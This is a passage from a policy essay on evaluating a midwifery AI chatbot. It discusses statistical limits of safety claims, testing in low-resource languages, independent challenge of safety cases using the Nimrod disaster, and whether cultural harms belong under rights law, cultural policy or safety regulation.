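The fifth claim is hard to establish. Suppose each set of villages has 400 home births in the year and about 12% take place without a midwife. Chance alone could then make the two shares differ by around 4.5 percentage points in either direction, and differences between villages would add to that, so the ministry couldn't show from a year's records that a rise had stayed within two points. It would have to include more villages, wait longer or accept a looser limit, and it should tell the district which it has chosen.

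Language also makes the tests harder. UNDP reports that systematic safety testing is not yet possible in most languages with little digital text, because models and automated judges can't process these languages well enough. Native speakers would have to write the cases and mark the answers by hand. The midwives should also be able to repeat the tests, which would meet the EU code's requirement that others can reproduce a result.

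On this evidence, nobody could honestly sign the safety case for the whole district. The ministry could justify a trial in ten villages, with a named person watching the records, once the contractor has removed the guardrail, passed the tests it can run in advance and agreed the limit with local people. This is more useful than a general approval or refusal. The safety case would still leave out losses that nobody had written into the claim, such as the end of apprenticeships or a change in how young women talk to their mothers.

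Safety cases can also give a false sense of security. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the companies and officials who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the task as paperwork. A contractor who wants to be paid also has a reason to find that the midwives are doing well. Someone independent should try to refute the contractor's safety case, ideally with the midwives' help, before the ministry relies on it.

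### Protecting the values without calling them safety

All of this could be done without calling it AI safety. The main treaty on economic, social and cultural rights recognises everyone's right to take part in cultural life, and the treaty on civil and political rights protects minorities' use of their own culture and language. Governments can also protect cultures through funding. The EU has set up a shared data space for cultural heritage, which il Giornale's *Se la cultura a misura di Ia diventa sempre più uniforme* presents as a way to train AI on material from more languages and traditions. CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger focus on linguistic diversity* reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Cornell Global AI Initiative took the issue to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

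Rights have a clear advantage over safety rules because people can object to how they were treated without having to show a risk. If a system discards a midwife's word because of prejudice, she has a complaint about equal treatment even if every mother survives. A village that nobody consulted can also complain without claiming a risk. Cultural policy can do things that no safety test can, such as paying an old midwife to train a young one, which might matter more to the tradition's survival than any of the chatbot's answers.

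However, human-rights treaties mainly bind governments, and courts usually act after the damage. By the time a court ruled on the loss of a tradition, there might be nobody left to teach it. Help Net Security's *AI security risks are also cultural and developmental* describes a study by an international group that included human-rights scholars. The study found that cultural harms build up across many vendors and systems, so no single actor is responsible for the risk. A culture ministry is unlikely to see a model before its release, and the engineers who do see it may not consider culture part of their job.

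What these problems are called matters less than whether someone with access to the system must look for them in time. When neglecting a language or a midwife's report can injure a patient, a safety regulator already has grounds to demand tests, and sending the problem to a culture ministry would delay them. Control over songs and remedies fits more naturally in contracts and property law, with OCAP and CARE as models. Relational autonomy has the weakest protection outside safety. EU laws on data protection and online platforms restrict deceptive design, but they and the AI Act barely address a user who freely hands over her decisions to a system that doesn't deceive her. Requiring companies to study long-term dependence and let outsiders check the results would give her something that neither rights law nor cultural policy now provides.
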